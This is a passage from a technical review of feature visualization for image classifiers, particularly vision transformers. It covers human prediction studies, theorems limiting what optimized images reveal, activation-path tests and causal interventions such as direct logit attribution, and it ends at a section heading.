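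Fel and colleagues adapted the occlusion task to compare MACO with the older Fourier recipe on VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance, leaving 174. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which saw Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency map, MACO images without it, or no images.

The units were the logits of 19 ImageNet classes, including Nile crocodile, cowboy boot, obelisk and broccoli. After six practice trials, participants answered 57 questions, one for each class and network. Those in the three groups with visualizations saw a grid of four optimized images each time. Each class had three photographs, so nobody saw the same one twice.

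In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues found that even the group without visualizations was right 83% of the time. They had followed Zimmermann's design, placing one square where it lowered the logit most and the other where it left the logit highest, and the second square often landed on the background. For the main study, they moved the second square to an object of another class or to another part of the same object, so that choosing the copy with the main object visible was no longer enough.

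They analysed the roughly 9,900 answers using logistic regression, which works with log-odds rather than percentages. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + v_{\text{group}} + n_{\text{network}} + u_{\text{participant}} + c_{\text{class}}$$

where the last two terms allow for participants who perform better than others and classes that are easier than others. Compared with no visualization, MACO raised the log-odds by 0.69 with the transparency map and by 0.92 without it. To see what 0.92 means, assume that people without visualizations are right 60% of the time. Their log-odds are then $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Adding 0.92 gives 1.33, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 79%. The table shows the same conversion for all three kinds of images. The Fourier gain follows by subtraction from the published comparisons.

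| Images shown | Gain in log-odds | From 50% | From 60% | From 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 0.26 (not significant) | 56% | 66% | 75% |
| MACO with transparency map | 0.69 | 67% | 75% | 82% |
| MACO without transparency map | 0.92 | 72% | 79% | 85% |

The standard error of the MACO gains is 0.13, so from a starting point of 60%, a 95% confidence interval for MACO without the map runs from about 75% to 83%. Both versions of MACO also beat the Fourier images significantly, by 0.43 with the map and 0.66 without it.

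Fourier images may still help a little. If the standard error of their gain is also about 0.13, the gain is two standard errors and misses significance only because the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. Zimmermann's improvement from 60% to 68% is 0.35 in log-odds, so both studies are compatible with a small benefit. This study gives no evidence that the transparency map directs attention to the parts of an image that matter, which is its purpose. The estimate was higher without the map, though the difference was not significant.

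### How much the study shows about the ViT

Participants predicted the ViT least accurately. Their log-odds of being correct were 0.49 lower for the ViT than for ResNet50 and 0.35 lower than for VGG16. Someone who is right 75% of the time about ResNet50 would be right roughly 65% of the time about the ViT. Accuracy did not differ significantly between VGG16 and ResNet50.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the ViT's optimized images were less informative, because the comparison averages over all four groups, including the people who saw no images. If the ViT's logits fell most when a square covered something people consider unimportant, the questions about the ViT would be harder for everyone. Testing whether its images were less informative would require comparing the gain over the control group on the ViT with the gain on the other networks.

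The regression doesn't estimate these separate gains, since it assumes that a given kind of image helps equally on all three networks. Fel and colleagues also fitted a version in which the gains could differ, and chose between the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for a better fit but rises by 2 for each parameter. The simpler version scored 11481 and the other 11482. Separate gains add six parameters, which raise the score by 12, so they must have improved the fit by about 11 points. In a likelihood-ratio test, that improvement would have a p-value of about 0.09, which is too weak to show that the gains differed but is also poor evidence that they were the same. The study therefore supports the claim that MACO images help on average across the three networks, but doesn't separately establish that they help with the ViT.

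The choice of units also limits what the results show about understanding. Someone who recognizes broccoli in an optimized image can look for the copy of the photograph in which the broccoli is visible, but the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. A group that received only class names would have shown whether the images conveyed anything more, such as which part of the object matters most. The questions in which both squares covered the same object probably came closest to testing this.

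Channels inside a ViT usually have no name like "broccoli", so a person who is good at finding broccoli may have no idea how to use an image of gravel mixed with fur. Fel and colleagues also had no group that saw dataset examples, so their study cannot show whether MACO has closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found between synthetic images and such examples. Fel and colleagues suggest that the older images did worse because they lacked realism and people used them in isolation. They recommend using feature visualization alongside other methods.

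### Rating and naming the images from *VITAL*

In the main user study for *VITAL*, 58 volunteers completed three tasks. First, they rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's images matched each of ten class names. Next, in ten more cases, they rated how well the optimized images matched photograph crops that strongly activated an inner unit. Finally, they described each of nine unlabeled class images in a word or short phrase, and a language model scored how close each description was to the correct class name.

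*VITAL*'s images received far more scores of 4 or 5 than MACO's in both rating tasks. In the naming task, the median similarity to the correct name was more than 0.2 higher for *VITAL* than for the other methods. The similarity at the fifth percentile was close to 0.5 for *VITAL*, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

Rating a class image next to its name is the easiest of these tasks, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the name tells viewers what they should see. A blurry orange shape may look like a reasonable goldfish when the word "goldfish" appears above it. Free naming removes this hint, so it is better evidence that people can recognize the images.

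Participants can recognize the class in an image without learning how the network detects it. *VITAL*'s default class images depend on labelled photographs and not on the class logit, so a participant who writes "espresso" has recognized what those photographs show. This answer doesn't show whether the network relies on the cup, the foam or the saucer.

The task with inner units depends more directly on the model, because the units' activations determine which crops people see. But participants judge whether an optimized image resembles highly activating crops, and *VITAL* uses the same kind of crops as references during optimization. A method that displayed one of the crops could get a perfect rating. *VITAL*'s advantage over MACO therefore partly reflects the type of information each method starts with. The description of the study also doesn't name the network used to generate the rated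 images, so the scores can't be taken as evidence about ViTs.

### *VITAL*'s prediction test

Görgün and colleagues also ran a prediction test with 42 people, modelled on the occlusion studies. They used four class units and nine inner units of ResNet50. For the class units only, they included DeepInversion, which makes class images by matching stored activation statistics and raising the class score.

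| Images shown | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| *VITAL* | 100% | 95.24% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.86% | 88.89% |
| Fourier | 90.48% | 87.30% |

Participants' confidence followed a similar pattern. For inner units, it averaged 2.43 out of 3 with *VITAL*, 2.14 with MACO and 2.05 with the Fourier images.

The study's design implies that these percentages come from only 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units, and the published figures fit those totals exactly. *VITAL*'s lead over MACO was therefore three answers for class units and eight for inner units. Görgün and colleagues report no significance test. With so few answers, and several from each person, chance could explain much of the difference.

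The high scores are also hard to interpret because no group worked without visualizations. Fel and colleagues' pilot participants reached 83% with no help, so the Fourier images may have contributed little to a score of 87%. The scores for MACO and Fourier images on inner units were higher than those in the earlier studies of convolutional channels. Easier questions or the selection of units or participants could explain this difference.

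### Naming features of a sparse autoencoder

Zhou and colleagues ran a pilot study of EnergyDPS, the sampler that uses a diffusion model, with four human raters and two AI raters, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. For each of 100 randomly chosen SAE features, the raters saw a grid of four images from one method at a time, without being told which method it was. They described what the four images had in common and rated how clearly they could see it, from 1 (no shared concept visible) to 4 (very clear).

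| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but its lead varied widely. It was 0.13 points over MACO for the first human rater and 2.55 for the third. The third rater gave nearly every MACO grid the lowest possible score, and so probably applied the scale differently from the others.

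The published human averages are 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. These match the averages of the first three human raters only. Including the fourth changes them to about 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. EnergyDPS remains well ahead, but MACO now scores higher than DiffExplainer, so with this few raters, one person can change the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the raters agreed on what they saw. They turned the descriptions into vectors using CLIP's text encoder and computed the variance, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. The variance was 0.2505 for EnergyDPS, 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2917 for MACO. The small difference between EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer suggests that clearer images did not make the descriptions much more similar. Part of the variance may come from wording, since "bird wing" and "feathers" can describe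 the same pattern.

Raters could agree about the images even if their description did not fit the feature. In the experiment that steered EnergyDPS towards a great white shark, raters would probably have agreed on "shark" and given the images high clarity scores, even though the shark came from the added objective. The pilot did not ask raters for predictions about new photographs, so it could not detect such a mistake. Raters also did not score dataset examples, and the features came from a convolutional network.

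### Testing a ViT's inner channels

*VITAL*'s prediction test and the EnergyDPS pilot do not establish whether optimized images help people predict the inner channels of a ViT. An experiment could test this on randomly chosen hidden channels from several feed-forward layers, with separate groups seeing no references, optimized images, dataset examples, or both kinds of images. Borowski and colleagues suggest testing the combination because each kind of image might supply information that the other lacks. In Ghiasi and colleagues' example, someone who saw both the gravel image and the lizard photograph would have reason to guess that the channel responds to the pebbles.

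Some of the test photographs should have moderate activations, as Borowski and colleagues also propose, and others should help distinguish between possible explanations for a channel's activation. For the channel whose optimized image mixed grass and snow, a useful pair would be a wolf indoors and an empty snowfield. A participant who had learned only to expect wolves would choose the wrong photograph. Occlusion could test such explanations within a single photograph, but attention can make a channel active at one patch because of something in another. The researcher would need to measure how the channel's total activation changes rather than assume that the most active patch is the one that matters.

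Such a study would also need many more answers than *VITAL*'s test. It would need about 440 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 80% and 72% at the usual 5% significance level. Answers from the same person, or about the same channel, are not fully independent, so the actual number would have to be higher.

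## Mathematical limits and tests of reliability

In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants used optimized images to predict channel responses better than chance, but they were still often wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked when such predictions can be guaranteed. They treat a channel or logit as a function that assigns an activation to every image, so an optimized image approximates the input at which this function is largest. Their main theorem is that one can infer almost nothing about the function's other values from its maximum without already knowing a great deal about the function.

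### What a maximum reveals about other inputs

Let $x$, from 0 to 1, measure how clearly an image shows red and black spots. Two units respond to $x$ as follows:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x)$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so both can have the same optimized image, one with very clear spots. Suppose $x$ is about 0.5 in ordinary photographs of ladybugs, because the insects are small or partly hidden. The first unit doesn't respond to these photographs, while the second responds as strongly as it can. Any guess about the response at 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two units.

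The function $f_2$ is at its maximum for every $x$ from 0.5 upwards, so the optimization could also stop at 0.5. A slight slope removes this tie. If the first unit rises to 0.02 at $x = 0.5$ and the second to 0.98, and both then rise to 1 at $x = 1$, only $x = 1$ is optimal for either, but the units still respond very differently at 0.5.

The theorem generalizes this example to images with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 and activations between 0 and 1. It assumes that feature visualization works perfectly and returns the lowest and highest points along with their activations:

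$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

Let $D$ be any rule, including a person's judgement, for turning this information into a prediction of the whole function. One such rule ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint, $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$. It is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule has a better guarantee. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ in a class $\mathcal{G}$, the class contains a function $f'$ with

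$$\Phi(f') = \Phi(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_x \big|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The class $\mathcal{G}$ can be all functions, all neural networks, or all networks that minimize the average error on some training distribution. It can also be the monotone functions, which never change direction, or the piecewise affine functions, which consist of straight pieces.

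The proof needs only a pair like $f_1$ and $f_2$. Since $\Phi$ is the same for both, the rule makes the same prediction $g(x)$ for both, and

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(x)| \;\le\; |f_1(x) - g(x)| + |g(x) - f_2(x)|$$

Therefore, at least one of the two errors is half the gap or more, and at the midpoint the gap is the whole range. A network with a single hidden ReLU unit can compute either function exactly, so even simple networks can provide these counterexamples.

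A second theorem covers the easier task of telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Here too, no rule can guarantee a correct answer for every image.

Both theorems concern the worst input, and a prediction could be much more accurate for most images. In the example, however, the two units differ by an average of 0.5 over all $x$, so any prediction has an average error of at least 0.25 for one of them.

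Dataset examples have the same limitation. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer dataset examples to optimized images.

### Assumptions that would help

Knowing more about the function can improve the guarantee, but most of the assumptions that Geirhos and colleagues examined were too weak.

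| Assumption about the function | Predicting its values | Telling whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, piecewise affine or monotone | no better guarantee than the midpoint | no guarantee |
| Convex | errors of a quarter of the range remain possible | no guarantee |
| Known limit on steepness | no guarantee in general | only if the limit is low |
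| Affine, several inputs | no guarantee in general | no guarantee in general |
| Affine with one input, or constant | exact | always possible |

A limit on steepness is a number $L$ such that $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,|x-x'|$ for all inputs. If a function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and $L=1$, it must be a straight line between those points. If $L=1.2$, its value at $x=0.5$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the midpoint, 0.5, is a good guess. If $L=2$, both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are possible, and the limit no longer guarantees that the guess is good. Adversarial examples show that trained classifiers can be very steep. Training a network to resist such examples tends to make it less steep, but not necessarily enough to restore the guarantee.

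Even an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant, can be ambiguous when it has several inputs. Let $x_1$ measure the spots in an image and $x_2$ the leaf behind them, and compare

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = 1 - x_2$$

An image with spots and no leaf maximizes the activation of both units. The spots show what the first unit responds to, but the second unit ignores them and is only suppressed by leaves. For a ladybug on a leaf, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first unit's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.

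Here a regularizer adds useful information. If the inputs have no bounds and the objective includes a penalty on the squared size of the image, then

$$\arg\max_x\; \big(w\cdot x - \lambda\|x\|^2\big) = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

The optimized image is proportional to the unit's weights, which are $(1, 0)$ for the first unit and $(0, -1)$ for the second, so the two units have different optimized images. In a ViT, this reasoning applies to the linear filters that turn patches into tokens, but not to logits or channels inside the blocks, because attention, normalization and the GELU make those nonlinear functions of the image.

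### Whether optimized images take the same path as photographs

The theorem does not show how misleading optimized images are in networks used in practice, so Geirhos and colleagues proposed a test. If an image optimized for the "cat" logit explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They ran the test on Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, using Olah and colleagues' method to make ten images for each of ten randomly chosen class logits. They fed these images and ImageNet validation photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassified. At each layer, they compared two images by the Spearman correlation of their activations, which measures how similarly the images rank the layer's units from least to most active. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

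$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{photo, optimized}} - r_{\text{different classes}}}{r_{\text{same class}} - r_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The score is 1 if an optimized image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of different classes resemble one another.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane or a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same overall result.

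A mismatch in the earliest layers matters little, since an optimized image may have unnatural colours or textures and still show the right parts. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because Olah and colleagues described some of those layers as responding to parts of objects. Some agreement in the last layers is unavoidable, because the optimization raised the final logit, and similar late activations can arise from different earlier ones.

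Two features of the measure may exaggerate the mismatch. First, in early layers, photographs of the same class may be barely more similar than photographs of different classes. If the two correlations were 0.12 and 0.10, a change of 0.02 would move the score from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the difference was below 0.01, which removes only the worst cases. Second, the comparison seems to depend on position. The largest layer contributes 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, so a cat's ear in an unusual place would count as a mismatch. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, whereas optimized images often repeat parts across the picture. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

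An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain this result. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the baseline photographs with two other collections, ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but is harder for standard models, and NINCO, which contains none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class within these collections were still much more similar to one another than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. However, Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that optimized images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

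They conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than the evidence, which comes from ten logits of one convolutional network and one method of making the images. The result does show that a recognizable image can produce a high logit through unusual intermediate activations.

Passing the test would not prove an image reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass and still wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs. A method such as *VITAL*, which pulls intermediate activations towards those of photographs, also has an advantage because its objective is closely related to what the test measures.

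### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the same test, with Pearson correlation, to images optimized from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise. The objective raises the target's activation and penalizes changes in the activations of a chosen layer $\ell$:

$$\max_x\; a(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\|h_\ell(\tau(x)) - h_\ell(\tau(x_0))\big\|$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector of activations at that layer and $\tau$ is a random transformation, the same for both images. Ordinary optimized images again took a different path from photographs. Accentuated images took a path similar to that of photographs, and on average they resembled photographs of the class more than those photographs resembled one another.

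A visualization could score higher than real photographs if optimization strengthens what photographs of a class share and leaves their differences unchanged. Suppose each photograph's activations consist of a pattern common to the class plus an equally strong pattern of its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the common part in one of them raises its correlation with the others to $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$.

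The penalty rewards natural activations at one layer, so it produces part of the agreement by design. With $\lambda = 0$, the images drifted towards ordinary optimized images, and with a large $\lambda$ they stayed close to the original photograph. A natural path also doesn't guarantee that a feature was present in the photograph. When a photograph of an iguana strongly inhibited certain logits, accentuating them could add features of a school bus, although the model had not associated any such features with the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends combining the images with an attribution map.

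### The missing test on a vision transformer

No one appears to have published a repeat of the path test on a vision transformer, and Geirhos and colleagues caution that other networks might give different results. The closest evidence for ViTs comes from scores that measure something else. On Fel and colleagues' plausibility score, MACO images produce activations closer to those of photographs than Fourier images do. But without the usual distance between two photographs of the same class, nobody can tell whether the MACO activations are close enough.

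Repeating the test would require choosing suitable activations. In the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary, the Spearman correlation would depend on the choice of axes. Cosine similarity is safer there because rotation doesn't change it. Spearman correlation makes sense for the hidden channels of the feed-forward layers. Averaging each channel over the patches would keep an object's position from dominating the result.

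### The most probable image and a typical one

An optimized image may also be unrepresentative. Zhou and colleagues object that regularized ascent finds only the mode, or highest point, of a distribution over images. In many dimensions, the mode can be very unlike typical images from that distribution.

The standard Gaussian distribution shows how. Let an image have $d = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is

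$$p(x) \propto e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$$

which is highest at the origin, where every value is 0. But the squared length of a random image is the sum of 150,528 squares that average 1 each, so its typical length is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

The samples' distance from the mode has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, and nearly all samples lie between 386 and 390 units away. If 0 stands for mid-grey, the most probable image is a plain grey square, but typical images look like static.

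The reason is that there is far more space at a large distance from the origin than near it. The probability density of the length $r$ is proportional to

$$r^{\,d-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The second factor favours images near the origin, but with $d = 150{,}528$ the first outweighs it until $r$ reaches about 388. Zhou and colleagues bound the probability that a sample's length is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the typical length:

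$$P\big(\|x\| \le \alpha\sqrt{d}\big) \;\le\; e^{-(1-\alpha^2)^2 d/4}$$

For half the typical length, the bound is $e^{-21168}$, which is effectively zero. Running an imperfect optimization several times doesn't solve the problem if every run ends near the mode. To reach typical images, the runs would have to miss the mode by hundreds of units.

Adding a unit to the example shows that an atypical image need not be misleading. Let the unit be linear, with $a(x) = w\cdot x$ and $\|w\| = 1$, and tilt the Gaussian towards high activations, as EnergyDPS aims to do with natural images. The result is another Gaussian, centred at $\beta w$. With $\beta = 20$, the mode is exactly the pattern $20w$, which has an activation of 20. Typical samples also have activations around 20, but noise of length 388 obscures the pattern in them. The mode therefore explains this unit better than any single sample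 does, because a viewer would have to average many samples to see the same pattern.

An optimized image can therefore look unlike the images that normally activate a unit. Whether it misrepresents the unit depends on how the unit behaves between those images and the optimized one. A linear unit responds to the same pattern in every image, but a nonlinear unit may respond to something in the optimized image that plays no part in its response to ordinary photographs.

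Real photographs also differ from independent Gaussian noise. Most of their variation is in the low frequencies, so their effective number of dimensions is much smaller than 150,528. Optimized images can be too plain, like a grey square, but they can also have too much energy at high frequencies, as did the Fourier images that Fel and colleagues made for a ViT's logits. In those images, the activation objective must have outweighed the method's bias toward smoothness. MACO prevents both extremes by fixing the magnitudes, but it still searches for the phases that give the highest activation, so the arrangement of the image can remain atypical.

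Lowering an optimized image's activation to a natural level is not enough to make the image typical, because many different images can produce the same activation. Borowski and colleagues stopped optimizing GoogLeNet images once their activations matched those of strongly activating photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural than ordinary optimized images, had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

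### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

One reply to the theorem is that it covers every function a network could compute, whereas researchers study networks trained on photographs. If training rarely produces misleading units, researchers don't need a guarantee for all functions. A version of the theorem does apply to trained networks, but it allows the training distribution to be chosen to produce the counterexample, so it doesn't show that training on ImageNet produces misleading units.

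The better-than-chance predictions in the experiments with people support the reply to some extent, because they show that the images had some relation to the units they depicted. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, since a person's way of reading the images may suit some units. They argue that for every unit it suits, there is another with the same optimized image for which it fails. But that second unit matters only if training produces it. They accept that nobody knows how often training produces such units, and say that finding out would require solving major open problems in learning theory.

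A ViT's feed-forward channels show that part of the problem is realistic. Before the GELU, the layer adds a learned constant $b$, called a bias, to each channel:

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(k\cdot z + b)$$

For a single patch, the image that maximizes $k \cdot z$ also maximizes the activation, whatever the bias $b$, provided the maximum is positive. Suppose $k \cdot z$ is 6 for the optimized image and 1 for a typical patch of gravel. With $b = 0$, the channel's activation on the gravel is 0.84. With $b = -4$, it is practically zero, although the optimized image is the same. The optimized image can therefore show the right pattern without showing whether an ordinary amount of it activates the channel. A researcher can check this by running the network on a few photographs, because the theorem limits only what the optimized image reveals by itself.

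If simple functions are easier to understand from their maxima, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started from strongly activating photographs, ran gradient ascent and measured how sharply the gradient turned from step to step. People performed better on units whose gradient turned less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36, $p = 0.001$), but the correlation was weaker over all 512 steps. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, did not correlate with human performance (0.02, $p = 0.86$). They call this evidence preliminary, and it is too mixed to identify units whose images people can trust.

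The reply also assumes an honest network, because someone who controls a model's weights can deliberately make its optimized images misleading.

### Optimized images as a source of hypotheses

A more modest defence of feature visualization is that an optimized image only has to suggest an idea worth testing. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore a network but not to confirm claims about the network, and they advise combining it with dataset examples and other methods. Ghiasi and colleagues had already partly done this with ViTs when they compared their gravel image with a photograph and an activation map.

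The theorem doesn't apply to this defence, because a hypothesis doesn't have to be guaranteed correct. But the defence supports the label "gravel detector" only as a guess until someone tests it on photographs that weren't used to come up with it. It also doesn't help when a visualization leaves something out, such as a faint watermark that MACO's constraint suppresses.

Optimized images also need to add information beyond dataset examples, which are quicker to find and helped people more in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. Suppose dataset examples suggest the right description for 30 of 50 channels and optimized images for 20. The optimized images are still worth making if 8 of those 20 are channels that the examples got wrong, but they add much less if all 20 are among the same 30. Optimized images are more likely to correct the examples when a channel responds to something the dataset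 rarely contains, or when the photographs that activate it most share a background that it ignores.

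## Interventions that test whether a visualized feature drives predictions

An optimized image may suggest that a channel responds to grass and snow, and a researcher may then suspect that the model uses this channel to recognize wolves. The researcher can test the first claim by changing the grass or snow in a photograph and measuring the channel's activation. Testing the second requires changing that activation directly and measuring the wolf logit.

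Seeing the channel and the logit rise together would not settle the second claim. If most wolf photographs contain snow, any channel that detects snow will tend to be active when the wolf logit is high, even if nothing later in the network depends on it. The researcher therefore has to give the channel a different value, keep the photograph and the weights the same, and let the rest of the network recompute. Over $N$ photographs, the average effect of channel $i$ in block $l$ on the logit of class $c$ is

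$$E_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[s_c(x_n) - s_c\big(x_n;\; a_{l,i}\leftarrow \bar a\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar a$ is the replacement value. The photographs should be real, because an optimized image may combine patterns that the model seldom encounters together. The test also needs a control, since almost any change inside a network moves the logits a little. Replacing other channels in the same layer shows how much movement to expect.

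### Removing the object, the background or the fine detail

Ghiasi and colleagues masked parts of ImageNet training photographs and measured the effect on whole models. The photographs had bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the labelled object. Masking the inside of the box leaves only the background, and masking the outside leaves only the foreground. The table gives each network's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on complete photographs.

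| Network | Background only, top 5 | Foreground only, top 5 | Background only, top 1 | Foreground only, top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 31.59 | 95.64 | 16.98 | 93.70 |
| ViT-L/16 | 33.69 | 96.18 | 19.08 | 93.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.69 | 89.69 | 9.25 | 85.59 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.68 | 90.74 | 8.24 | 82.03 |

ViT-B/16 had the correct class among its five highest logits for 99.22% of the complete photographs and for about 31% when only the background was visible. Guessing would succeed on 0.5%. All four ViTs in the study outperformed all four convolutional networks in both conditions.

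The boxes separate object and background imperfectly. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that a rectangle around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet. ViTs may use this remaining background better, which could explain part of their lead when only the foreground is visible. The background-only images should contain little of the object, because the box usually encloses all of it. But the masked area still shows the object's size and proportions, so a long, low gap might suggest a snake.

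The ViTs' lead has two other possible explanations. ViTs may tolerate large blank areas better than convolutional networks, which would help in both conditions. The models may also have memorized some backgrounds, since the test used training photographs. Repeating the test on new photographs, with plausible image content in place of the mask, would help rule out both.

ViTs lost less accuracy than ResNets when low-pass filtering removed high frequencies from the images, and Ghiasi and colleagues conclude from this that ViTs depend less on high-frequency texture. But the filter also removes fine edges, not only textures such as fur and gravel, so the result doesn't isolate texture from other fine detail.

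Neither experiment tests the grass-and-snow channel. Masking the background changes the activations of many of ViT-B/16's 36,864 hidden channels at once. The model could have kept the same 31.59% of its accuracy even if this channel had no effect on any logit.

### Cutting off the class token

Ghiasi and colleagues changed how information reaches the prediction in ViT-B/16 by keeping the class token out of the first 11 blocks. They obtained the token they inserted before the last block by running the model without any patches, so it had the same value for every image and could receive information about a particular image only in block 12.

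When the class token could read the patches only in the last of the 12 blocks, top-1 accuracy fell by just 5.6 percentage points, and top-5 accuracy fell from 97.16% to 94.18%. The last block can therefore collect most of the necessary information by itself. In the intact model, the class token might also collect this information earlier, so the result does not show that collection normally happens only in the last block. The reverse experiment would let the class token read the patches in the first 11 blocks but not in the last.

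Ghiasi and colleagues also applied the classification head to the patch tokens after the last block, without retraining it. Accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patch positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. These results support their view that the last block spreads information across all tokens.

These results suggest testing a channel in a middle block by changing its activation at the patch tokens as well as the class token. Changing it only at the class token might miss most of the channel's influence.

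### A channel's direct contribution to a logit

Direct logit attribution estimates a channel's contribution without changing the model. Let $v_{l,i}$ be a feed-forward channel's output weights, its row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. Leaving aside everything between the channel and the classification head, the channel contributes

$$d_{l,i\to c} = a^{\mathrm{cls}}_{l,i}\,\big(v_{l,i}\cdot w_c\big)$$

If the activation at the class token is 3 and the dot product is 0.2, the channel adds 0.6 to the logit. If the dot product with another class's weights is 0.18, the channel adds 0.54 to that class's logit, so it does little to separate the two classes.

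The formula omits the final normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their spread $\sigma$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. With $\sigma$ held at its value for the photograph, the contribution becomes

$$\frac{a^{\mathrm{cls}}_{l,i}}{\sigma}\;\big(g\odot(v_{l,i}-\bar v_{l,i})\big)\cdot w_c$$

where $\bar v_{l,i}$ is the mean of the output weights. In the example, a spread of 2 would halve the contribution to 0.3 if the gains are 1 and the mean is 0. Actually removing the channel would also change $\sigma$, and so would slightly rescale every other contribution.

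A larger omission is the channel's effect on later layers. A channel in block 6 changes the inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers in six later blocks. Its activations at the patch tokens make no direct contribution, because the head takes only the class token as input. The activation map for the grass-and-snow channel was bright on background patches, so most of its influence on the wolf logit, if it has any, would have to pass through attention.

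Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, calculate this route for CLIP's ViTs, where the direct effects of feed-forward layers are nearly the same for every image. They follow a channel's output from each token through every later attention head to the model's output. With a class weight vector in place of CLIP's output projection, their formula gives

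$$\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{p}\; a_{l,i,p}\;A^{l',h}_{p}\;\big(w_c\cdot W^{l',h}\,v_{l,i}\big)$$

Here $A^{l',h}_{p}$ is the attention from the class token to token $p$, and $W^{l',h}$ is the linear map that head $h$ applies to its input. Suppose the channel has an activation of 2 on 60 snowy patches, one head gives each of these patches an attention weight of 0.01, and the last factor is 0.5. The contribution through that head is 60 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6, although the direct contribution of these patches is zero. The sum omits normalization and any path through later feed-forward layers or through several attention layers in turn.

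In CLIP's ViT-B/32, these second-order effects were strongest for channels in layers 8 to 10. Each channel had a significant effect on less than 2% of images. An effect of 0.6 on 2% of photographs averages 0.012 across all photographs, so a test should report results separately for photographs that activate the channel.

Gandelsman and colleagues also described each channel's effect in words by approximating its direction in CLIP's output with the vectors of a few texts. For one channel in layer 9, the texts included "snowy", "frost" and a phrase describing a picture with falling snowflakes, but also "closings" and "advent". These texts describe what the channel adds to the output, whereas an optimized image shows what activates it. If the two agree, a researcher has more reason to run an ablation.

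### Ablation and self-repair

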